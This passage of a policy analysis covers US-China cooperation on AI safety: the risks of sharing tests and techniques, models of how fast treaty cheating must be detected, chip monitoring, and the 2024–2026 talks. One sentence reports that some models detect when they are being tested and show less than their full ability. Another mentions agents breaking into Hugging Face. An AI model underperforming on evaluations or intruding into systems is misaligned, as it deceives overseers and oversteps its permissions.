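Shared protocols have the lowest rating on every risk because they record what experts in both countries already know. A protocol can require that nobody be able to steal a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, without describing any company's defences. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that experts drafting such a standard could still reveal weaknesses in existing security.

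The value of a protocol has to come from making two countries' results comparable, since neither side learns much it did not know.

The ratings differ only slightly. Verification and evaluations are half a step apart on three of the four risks and the same on the fourth, and no rating in the table is worse than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues add that their findings are not a reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

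### How safety work makes a model more capable

Many AI safety techniques, unlike nuclear weapon locks, also make the technology more capable. The standard example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A model writes several answers to a request, and people mark which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model until the second gives its answers high scores.

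Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. If the raters reject instructions for making a weapon, the model learns to refuse such requests. If they also prefer answers that are correct and do what the user asked, it becomes more useful. A laboratory that learns this technique to make its model refuse dangerous requests can therefore also use it to make a better product. According to RAND, the technique can teach a model any values, whether freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

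Research into a model's inner workings is mainly meant to give people evidence that a system is safe, but according to RAND, it has in a few cases inspired new designs that run more efficiently. These designs are no safer, and they help developers who have few chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

Other techniques deliberately make a model less capable in some areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data, and for methods that permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Neither would do much to make a rival's AI more capable. But a filter has to specify which material is dangerous, so a government that shared a good one might reveal to its rival which published facts matter most for building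 a weapon.

*Safetywashing* (2024) provides the best measurements of how closely AI safety and capability are correlated. It compares models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general capability. Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Scores for truthfulness and alignment rose with capability, while scores for bias and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were largely unrelated to it. More capable models tended to score worse on tests of weaponization risk.

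Safety and capability scores can rise together without any safety technique having improved capability, because a model that knows more will probably do better on a truthfulness test even if its developers have done no safety work. The correlation therefore supports the sceptics less than it appears to. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier. To show that sharing a technique strengthens a rival, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without that technique.

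### When a gift is worth its price

Sheehan accepts that there is sometimes a "fine line" between learning how to test for a dangerous ability and learning how to build it. He wants exchanges to add much more to safety than to capability, as with his hypothetical technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The security formula gives a rough idea of how far the balance must favour safety.

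Suppose a state already uses the technique. Let *L* be the loss it expects to suffer from accidents with its rival's AI, and *R* the rival's capability, measured in the same units. If "25 percent safer" means that *L* falls by a quarter, the state should share the technique if

0.25 × *L* > ψ × 0.02 × *R*, or *L* > 0.08 × ψ × *R*

If *R* is 100 and ψ is one, the first technique is worth sharing only if *L* is above 8. At the same values, a technique that made the rival's AI 5 percent safer and 10 percent more capable would be worth sharing only if *L* were above 200. Even a government that greatly fears accidents should therefore share selectively, and one that hardly fears them should share neither technique.

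Supporters of sharing often reply that China's researchers will eventually discover the same things themselves. RAND grants this in part but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI begins to progress much faster. Both sides overlook that early discovery by the rival reduces the benefit of sharing as well as the harm. If the rival would find a technique in six months anyway, sharing it brings six months of safer AI and six months of stronger AI, so the case for sharing still depends on whether an accident in those months is a bigger worry than the rival's extra strength. Casper and colleagues report estimates that the best models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, which suggests how short a lead in AI can be, although a single technique might stay secret for longer.

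Much knowledge also passes between rival states without government help. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. From 2017 to 2022, the last year in Bucknall and colleagues' data, American papers on AI safety had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that some of China's biggest laboratories, including Baidu, use open-source code from Anthropic to govern how AI agents communicate. An official exchange can strengthen a rival only if it shares something laboratories do not already publish.

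That knowledge can flow in both directions. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power and may make the next breakthrough in testing. Each government can also learn about the other through talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This gives Chinese officials a reason for suspicion, and according to *MAD problem*, some in China fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain the country's technical secrets.

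### Why a weapons test can give away secrets

A government that wants to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon needs people who know how such weapons are made. A model that repeats a textbook adds little danger, so a good test focuses on the steps where an amateur would get stuck. Anyone who reads the questions can see which steps are hard, and the marking guide may explain how to complete them.

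Tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons are even harder to share, because the correct answers may be classified. If an American expert tells a Chinese colleague that a model correctly answered a question about warhead design, the expert confirms secret information.

Tests of whether a model invents facts or gives biased answers involve no sensitive knowledge, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin there. But rivals want to cooperate because of other dangers. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that the United States and China start with how to test models for the most extreme risks, where a shared test is most likely to reveal something sensitive. If technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests that officials discuss their broader approach to testing instead. They could explain, for instance, how often developers must repeat a test and who checks the results,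 without describing any test questions.

RAND would rather begin with incident reporting and risk management than with technical methods. It also suggests comparing lessons from running a safety institute and definitions of the "red lines" at which a model becomes a serious concern. These subjects overlap heavily with the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as safest, so the sceptical and the hopeful analyses agree about where to start, but they disagree about whether to go on to joint tests.

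### A test for dangerous cyber capability

Suppose two states agree to test whether their models can break into computer networks. Each task is a practice network with a hidden file, and the model passes if it retrieves the file. State A's best model passes 60 tasks out of 100 and state B's passes 45. What each state learns depends on what they share:

| What the states share | What each learns about the other | How it could use this |
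|---|---|---|
| The protocol: the kinds of task, the tools and time allowed, and the marking rules | What the other considers dangerous and how thorough its method is | To improve its own tests, or to give its developers a target |
| The scores | How capable the other's models are and who is ahead | To prepare defences, or to speed up if it is behind |
| The test items: the practice networks and their solutions | Which weaknesses the other's experts know about and how to exploit them | To train a model to attack |

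Sharing only the protocol reveals the least, but even a protocol can contain useful techniques. A test is supposed to measure the most a model can do, and developers need techniques to bring that out. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. If the protocol includes the best of these techniques, the rival learns how to get more out of its models. If it leaves them out, B might get less out of its model than A does, and B's model would look safer than it is.

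From the scores, A learns that it is ahead and B learns that it is behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this can lead both sides to take less care. *Safetywashing* finds a link between safety scores and general ability, which suggests that a cyber score may also reveal more than skill at hacking. If two scores have a correlation of *r*, knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other to √(1 − *r*²) of its original size. A correlation of 0.9, positive or negative, leaves only 44 percent of the uncertainty, while a correlation of 0.3 leaves 95 percent. So the states could exchange bias scores without revealing much, but should think harder about exchanging scores that closely track what a model can do.

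The two states could also report only whether a model had crossed a threshold. If both treat 70 passes as dangerous, A and B can each report that their model is below 70, and neither learns who is ahead. A report that a model had crossed the threshold would be very sensitive.

The test items are the most useful to a rival that wants to attack. RAND warns that a test of cyber capability can double as training material. Because a computer can mark each attempt, a developer can let a model try every task thousands of times and reinforce whatever works. If a government built the practice networks to resemble its own power grid, sharing them would also reveal the grid's layout to its rival.

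Test items built from old software flaws that companies have already announced and fixed would tell a rival very little, and a government might share them more readily than its newest model's score. For secret items, Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments that keep the test data private while a model is tested. Both states would have to trust the environment. They could build it together, though joint infrastructure is rated separately in the table.

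Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear weapon locks, doubts that governments can cleanly separate safety from development. He told The Economist that data used to monitor AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for building AI. The cyber test supports his point, since a record of which attacks a model failed also shows engineers what to improve. *MAD problem* suggests that keeping the results of common tests private could ease this fear, whereas sharing them would probably require invasive checks, such as inspections, to verify that both sides were complying with the agreement.

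Withholding results is also risky, because neither state then learns whether the other's models are dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* describes this tension as a central research problem for verification, since a state has to show that it has kept its commitments while revealing as little as possible.

The example also shows a weakness in rating whole areas of research, because the risk within an area depends on what the states share. If they share only a protocol that leaves out methods for getting a model to perform better, their project belongs in the safest row of the first table. If they exchange test items, it belongs in the row for evaluations, which carries a moderate risk of exposing secrets. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists three possible forms of cooperation on evaluation: test protocols, jointly developed datasets, and joint attacks on models under controlled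 conditions. A government could reasonably accept the protocols and refuse the datasets and joint attacks.

### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation, and they do not claim that their four risks are a complete list. They also did not set out to say definitively which subjects are best for cooperation. A government choosing among them needs to weigh the benefits too. A moderate risk of exposing secrets may be worth taking for a test that would stop a rival from releasing a model that helps terrorists. The ratings also rest on argument and examples rather than measurement, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a risk is minimal or moderate and have no way to settle it.

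Later work has mostly repeated this conclusion rather than tested it. Casper and colleagues cite the 2025 paper for the view that research on managing AI's risks is often in rivals' mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They say that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to their report, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, companies that a leak would hurt. Their involvement makes the statement more credible, though it does not oblige the companies to share anything. Bucknall, Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents, so the report is not an independent check on the paper.

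Some facts in the 2026 report suggest that the ratings for evaluations are now too low, at least for cyberattacks. New models have raised the number of flaws that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had a model, Mythos, that was too good at finding such flaws to release publicly. A score or a test item from a model of that kind would be worth much more to a rival than anything available when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Casper and colleagues also report that some models can detect when they are being tested and may then show less than their full ability. Overcoming this requires stronger methods for drawing out a model's abilities, which are the methods a state would least like to share. The same developments also make a good test more valuable, so they do not show that rivals should stop talking about tests.

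Experiments could replace some of this judgement. Three teams could start with identical models and the same computing power, and spend a month trying to improve the models at one skill. One team would get no help, another would get a test protocol, and the third would get both the protocol and the test items. Researchers would then test all three models on tasks that none of the teams had seen. If the models scored 45, 46 and 58 respectively, the protocol would have helped very little and the test items a great deal. The skill could be a harmless one, such as repairing faulty software, so that the experiment wouldn't require training a model to be better at hacking.

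Companies could test Sheehan's percentages by training a model with and without a safety technique and measuring how much its dangerous behaviour and its general ability changed. Analysts could guess a model's abilities from its safety scores alone, then check those guesses against its actual results. Historians could trace the safety techniques that American laboratories have published to see which ones Chinese developers adopted and whether their models became safer, stronger or both.

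## Whether cheating can be detected in time

A limit on AI development is riskier for a state than a shared test, because a state that honours the limit while its rival secretly ignores it may lose the race. Whether such a limit can last depends partly on the *detection lag*, the time it takes the other side to discover a breach.

### Standards that need no policing

Some standards need no policing because neither state can gain by secretly breaking them. A government has no reason to agree to a shared glossary and then quietly use other definitions. Test methods are also safe to accept, since the state that receives one can try it on a model to see whether it works.

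Warnings about incidents are less simple, because a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing one. Its rival is then no worse off than it was without a warning channel, as long as it does not assume that silence means nothing happened. A warning channel can therefore be worth having without verification. But neither state should rely on a duty to report every serious incident unless it can detect unreported ones.

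Verification matters most when each state gives something up only because the other has promised to do the same. If both agree to pause their largest projects, they face the prisoner's dilemma again, because each would do better by secretly continuing.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

States that expect to go on dealing with each other can still cooperate in this game, because a state that cheats loses the other's future cooperation. Robert Axelrod made this argument famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Whether that loss outweighs the gain from cheating depends on how long the cheating goes undetected.

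Suppose the states make their choices every quarter. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a state gets each quarter while it cheats and its rival cooperates.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets while both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets once both have stopped cooperating.
- δ is the value today of one unit of payoff next quarter. It is lower if a government is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end.
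- *L* is the detection lag in quarters.

A state that keeps the deal forever gets *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R* / (1 − δ). A cheat gets *T* for *L* quarters, until its rival discovers the breach and stops cooperating for good, and *P* from then on. That adds up to [*T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*] / (1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

*R* ≥ *T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*, which simplifies to δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

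If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so each state must be able to discover cheating within six quarters. If δ is 0.8, it must do so within three. The condition leaves out the honest side's losses before cheating is discovered because they do not affect the cheat's choice, but they will matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to sign.

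Detection can deter cheating without being certain. If a breach has the same chance of being discovered every quarter and δ is 0.9, a chance of just over 11 percent a quarter is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Several mediocre methods may together deter cheating as well as one good one. Three independent methods that each had a 4 percent chance of finding the breach in a given quarter would together have an 11.5 percent chance.

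False alarms, however, make future cooperation worth less to both sides, because a mistaken accusation could end the deal. If the chance of that is 5 percent each quarter, δ in the condition falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the longest tolerable lag falls from six quarters to four. A monitoring system that raises too many false alarms therefore weakens the agreement, unless the two sides can investigate an alarm before they retaliate.

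### When the cheat wins first

The threat of punishment does not deter cheating if a secret project can give a state a decisive lead before its rivals discover the project, because they would then be unable to punish that state.

Let *w* be the chance that the cheat gains such a lead before discovery, and suppose that it then goes on getting *T* forever. The threat of punishment now works only in the remaining cases, so the condition becomes

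(1 − *w*) × δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the same payoffs, the longest lags that the deal can survive are:

| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of a decisive lead | 6 quarters | 3 quarters |
| *w* = 20 percent | 4 quarters | 2 quarters |
| *w* = 40 percent | 1 quarter | Less than 1 quarter |

Once *w*, the chance that the cheating state wins outright, passes 50 percent, even a very patient state would cheat. In practice *w* also grows with the detection lag, because a longer secret project has more time to succeed. Faster detection therefore shortens the period in which a state benefits from cheating and also lowers *w*. Sceptics and supporters of restraint disagree most sharply about *w*, since nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to settle the contest.

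### Models that nobody outside has seen

A rival can usually see what a company releases, but developers finish models and use them internally before the public hears of them. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model of two firms that choose between racing and pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research. Each firm sees its rival's AI model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag, so a firm that breaks a pacing deal can race unseen during that lag. If safety research moves at half the speed of full-speed AI development, two years of hidden racing produce a lead worth one year of full-speed development. The rival then starts racing too but never catches up.

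The more dangerous racing is, the longer the detection lag a pacing deal can survive. With the invented growth figures used earlier and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the model's formula gives a maximum lag of about 1.1 years if racing carries a 2.1 percent annual chance of disaster, 5.6 years at 2.5 percent and 11.8 years at 3 percent. Below 2 percent, no pacing deal holds, however quickly the firms detect a breach, while at 5 percent or more a deal can survive any lag.

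Those limits seem long because profits in the example grow by only 4 percent a year when both firms race. If the rates of growth, danger and discounting were all ten times as high, each limit would be a tenth as long, and the shortest would be about six weeks. An inspection system that was fast enough for one generation of AI could therefore be too slow for the next.

Unreleased models have already mattered in practice. A government that monitored only product launches would not have known about Anthropic's Mythos, or about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, until someone chose to disclose them.

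The developer's own government may not know much more. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have broad authority over companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight, and China has no central AI safety body with a similar mandate. Either government could therefore promise a limit in good faith while one of its companies broke it, and its rival would find it hard to tell whether the government had known about the breach.

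Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them and follow their research before deployment. Between rival states, each government would also have to believe the evaluators working in the other's companies, and Beijing might not accept an American group's reports on American laboratories.

Faster detection can give each side a reason to wait for the other to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently and learn of each other's decision only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, a firm gains little by stopping because its rival will not follow in time, so both may race until disaster strikes. With quicker news, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to do so only after confirming that the other has stopped.

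The problem is worse if each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop. At moderate levels of trust, quicker detection can at first remove an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof. Immediate stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. A fairly good monitoring system could therefore leave two governments each waiting for the other to stop first.

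### Whether chips should enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers monitoring AI chips with a small *guarantee processor* beside each chip, sealed in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. Two states that distrusted each other's engineers could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different answers.

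This hardware could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, the processors report what the chips do and governments respond to breaches themselves. In a ruleset agreement, the processors also block prohibited work, and nobody can change the rules without signatures from all or most of the members. Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, because states should prefer the agreement that gives the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning the race.

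They express this in a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. Let *U* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first defector wins if it doesn't. Defection does not pay if

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74 percent.

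Under verification alone, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers a breach, so *p* should stay fairly close to 50 percent for equal rivals. Under a ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own processors can race while its rival's chips are still restricted. It might also refuse to sign the regular updates that keep the rival's chips running, unless the agreement lets other members extend them. If *p* were 55 percent under verification and 80 percent under a ruleset, the left-hand side would be 0.74 under verification, so the state would comply, and 1.08 under the ruleset, so it would cheat.

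This comparison leaves out an advantage of rulesets. When a verification-only agreement collapses, both sides can turn large numbers of unrestricted chips to dangerous work the same day. Aarne and Petrie accept that a ruleset would be better if even a brief violation could bring decisive power. With monitoring close to real time, the defector would have to gain that power within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. The danger of a sudden collapse may also discourage defection. If that danger raised *d* to 25 percent, the agreement would hold for any *p* below 89 percent.

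The most doubtful assumption behind the result is the value of *U*. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise, but say that a state that valued territory and resources in strict proportion to their quantity would put it between 2 and 10. Even if cheating is detected instantly, the first state to defect has about an even chance of beating an equal rival. So if *d* is 10 percent, no monitoring system can deter a state that values victory at more than about 2.2 times the status quo. Detection could help deter such a state only if it feared catastrophe more.

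They also concede that most states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest safe value of *p* would fall from 74 to 68 percent, a modest change that favours the defector.

Inspectors would have to protect the hardware from sabotage. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining perhaps one finished device in every 1,000. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and if it contained 5,000, they would have a 99 percent chance. Sampling works much less well against theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

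### What inspectors can check today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verifying a limit on AI into two jobs, checking what a state declares about its computing and checking that it has not left anything out.

New chips are the easiest part to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and three companies make the specialised memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. The United States already does some tracking by itself. VOA's Ukrainian service reports that the rules of November 2026 require data centres to investigate who their customers are, and that restrictions on renting to Chinese companies begin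 at roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. China denounced the rules, so they are a poor model for an agreement, but they make companies collect some of the information an agreement would need.

Older chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal where a chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

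Satellites can find large data centres because cooling them takes conspicuous equipment. One automated method found every data centre in its sample above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

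By a rough calculation, such a site with 10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need just over nine months to complete the 10²⁶ operations that some AI laws use as a threshold for the most advanced models. A site with 100,000 chips would need about a month, which would leave inspectors little time to find it before the model was finished.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how much checking a strict limit can require. It calls for inspectors in data centres and reruns of declared work to confirm the declarations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring would begin at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, hundreds of times below the size satellites can reliably detect. They note that their estimate of what satellites can detect comes from one piece of public research, and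 intelligence agencies may do better.

The operator of a known data centre might say that its chips are only answering users' requests when some are secretly training a new model. Training draws electric current in a different pattern, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an external sensor could detect it. The sensor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that the test counted, typically within three seconds. If verification worked this well at every declared site, hidden training there would be detected almost immediately.

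That is a long way off, because Kimpson monitored one chip running small models in a laboratory. The system gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 10,000 chips each gave a false alarm that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. The method also requires an honest recording of permitted work at the start, and an operator who corrupts that recording can prevent the monitor from detecting cheating without anyone noticing.

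Other tools are further from use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips in a way both sides could trust, but it is still a schematic design. All these sensors can measure only what inspectors already know about, as with the cable in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which could measure only a known explosion.

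A developer can show inspectors an excellent safety test result, but the inspectors also need to know that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could rerun part of the declared training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Inspectors could also compare the total computation a developer declares with an estimate based on its data centre's electricity use. If the estimate were 100 units and the developer had declared 80, it would have to explain the other 20. Both methods still have unsolved technical problems, including how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

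For now, the best evidence of cheating may come from people. Baker and colleagues set out six largely separate ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and states will probably be able to evade these until research advances considerably. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, which need little new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. A secret project that needs hundreds of engineers gives many people the chance to talk, though fear or loyalty may keep them quiet. If AI took over more of the engineering, fewer people would know about the project.

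Better AI could also help a state evade inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands highly capable AI systems working against it. It also lists methods that researchers need to start developing early. If governments wait until they want a limit, the tools for checking it may still be years away.

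Rules for weapons are harder to check than rules for data centres. An inspector could confirm that a drone waits for a human order, but its owner could change the software the next day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons would face severe political challenges. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the American nor the Chinese government has explained how their understanding on keeping people involved in major military decisions would work.

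## What the United States and China have agreed, and what it shows

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had issued a statement about nuclear weapons, promised to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and reached an understanding about military AI that is known only from officials' accounts. They had not publicly agreed to anything about AI that would require inspections. Each government has described most of these steps in its own words, and their accounts differ in important ways.

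### From Geneva to Beijing

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments recognised a need for them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The meeting was about military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade. Each government then published its own account, and according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement or specific project.

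Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, but the talks lapsed. A badly matched delegation can explain one poor meeting, but not fully why nobody corrected the mismatch at a second. The mismatch may also have been a sign that Beijing expected to do little technical work.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. American and Chinese officials negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it.

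AI safety returned to the agenda in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too good at finding software flaws to release. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

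Trump visited Xi in Beijing that May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bessent said they would also set up an AI "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Guo described its purpose much more broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance, so the two sides had agreed to talk but not yet on what the talks would cover.

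### The September agreement

By 21 July the governments were planning AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to Reuters' sources, cited in Quartz (2026). On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade. The Chinese report of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence about AI, at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* gives a little more detail, reporting that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

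Xi's state visit to Washington followed. American officials had already announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents sat down, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note. Late on 25 September the White House published the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

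| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The rest of the wording is so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated it. Both texts give the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and refer to a "next" exchange, presumably because the governments counted the New York talks as the first. The American deadline would allow a meeting in October, while the Chinese text, like Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), puts it in November.

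Neither government defined what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, soon set a limit on the talks. He wrote that dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

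### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next exchange to cover ways to test advanced models before release and practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the agreement did not list model testing or human control. The speech is therefore weak evidence that China had agreed to discuss these subjects, though it is good evidence of what the US Treasury hoped for.

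Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry used similar words but did not mention limits on military systems.

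These accounts are compatible, since a general principle of human control would also cover armies. But Xi could have endorsed the principle without accepting the rule that Bessent described. If China later fielded an autonomous weapon, the United States would have no Chinese text to cite in objecting to it.

Trump's own remarks suggest that his conversation with Xi was not detailed. He said they both thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. Asked what that would mean, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. When he announced "joint guardrails" in Washington on 20 November, he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

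The effect of the military understanding depends on terms it leaves undefined. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve only an operation as a whole or every attack within it. If drones picked out 200 targets in one operation and an officer needed 30 seconds to check each, approving every target would take 100 minutes, while approving the operation would take a single decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to act faster than its opponents. It would lose much of that advantage if commanders had to approve every attack, but approving only whole operations would hardly slow it down.

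It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date, and EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or which incidents would qualify. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither is a technical specialist. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised, in which case they did not do the work Bessent had described.

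ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. Defence officials then held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). AI officials have no comparable routine to build on, so they are unlikely to have settled their thresholds faster.

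### What an incident channel requires

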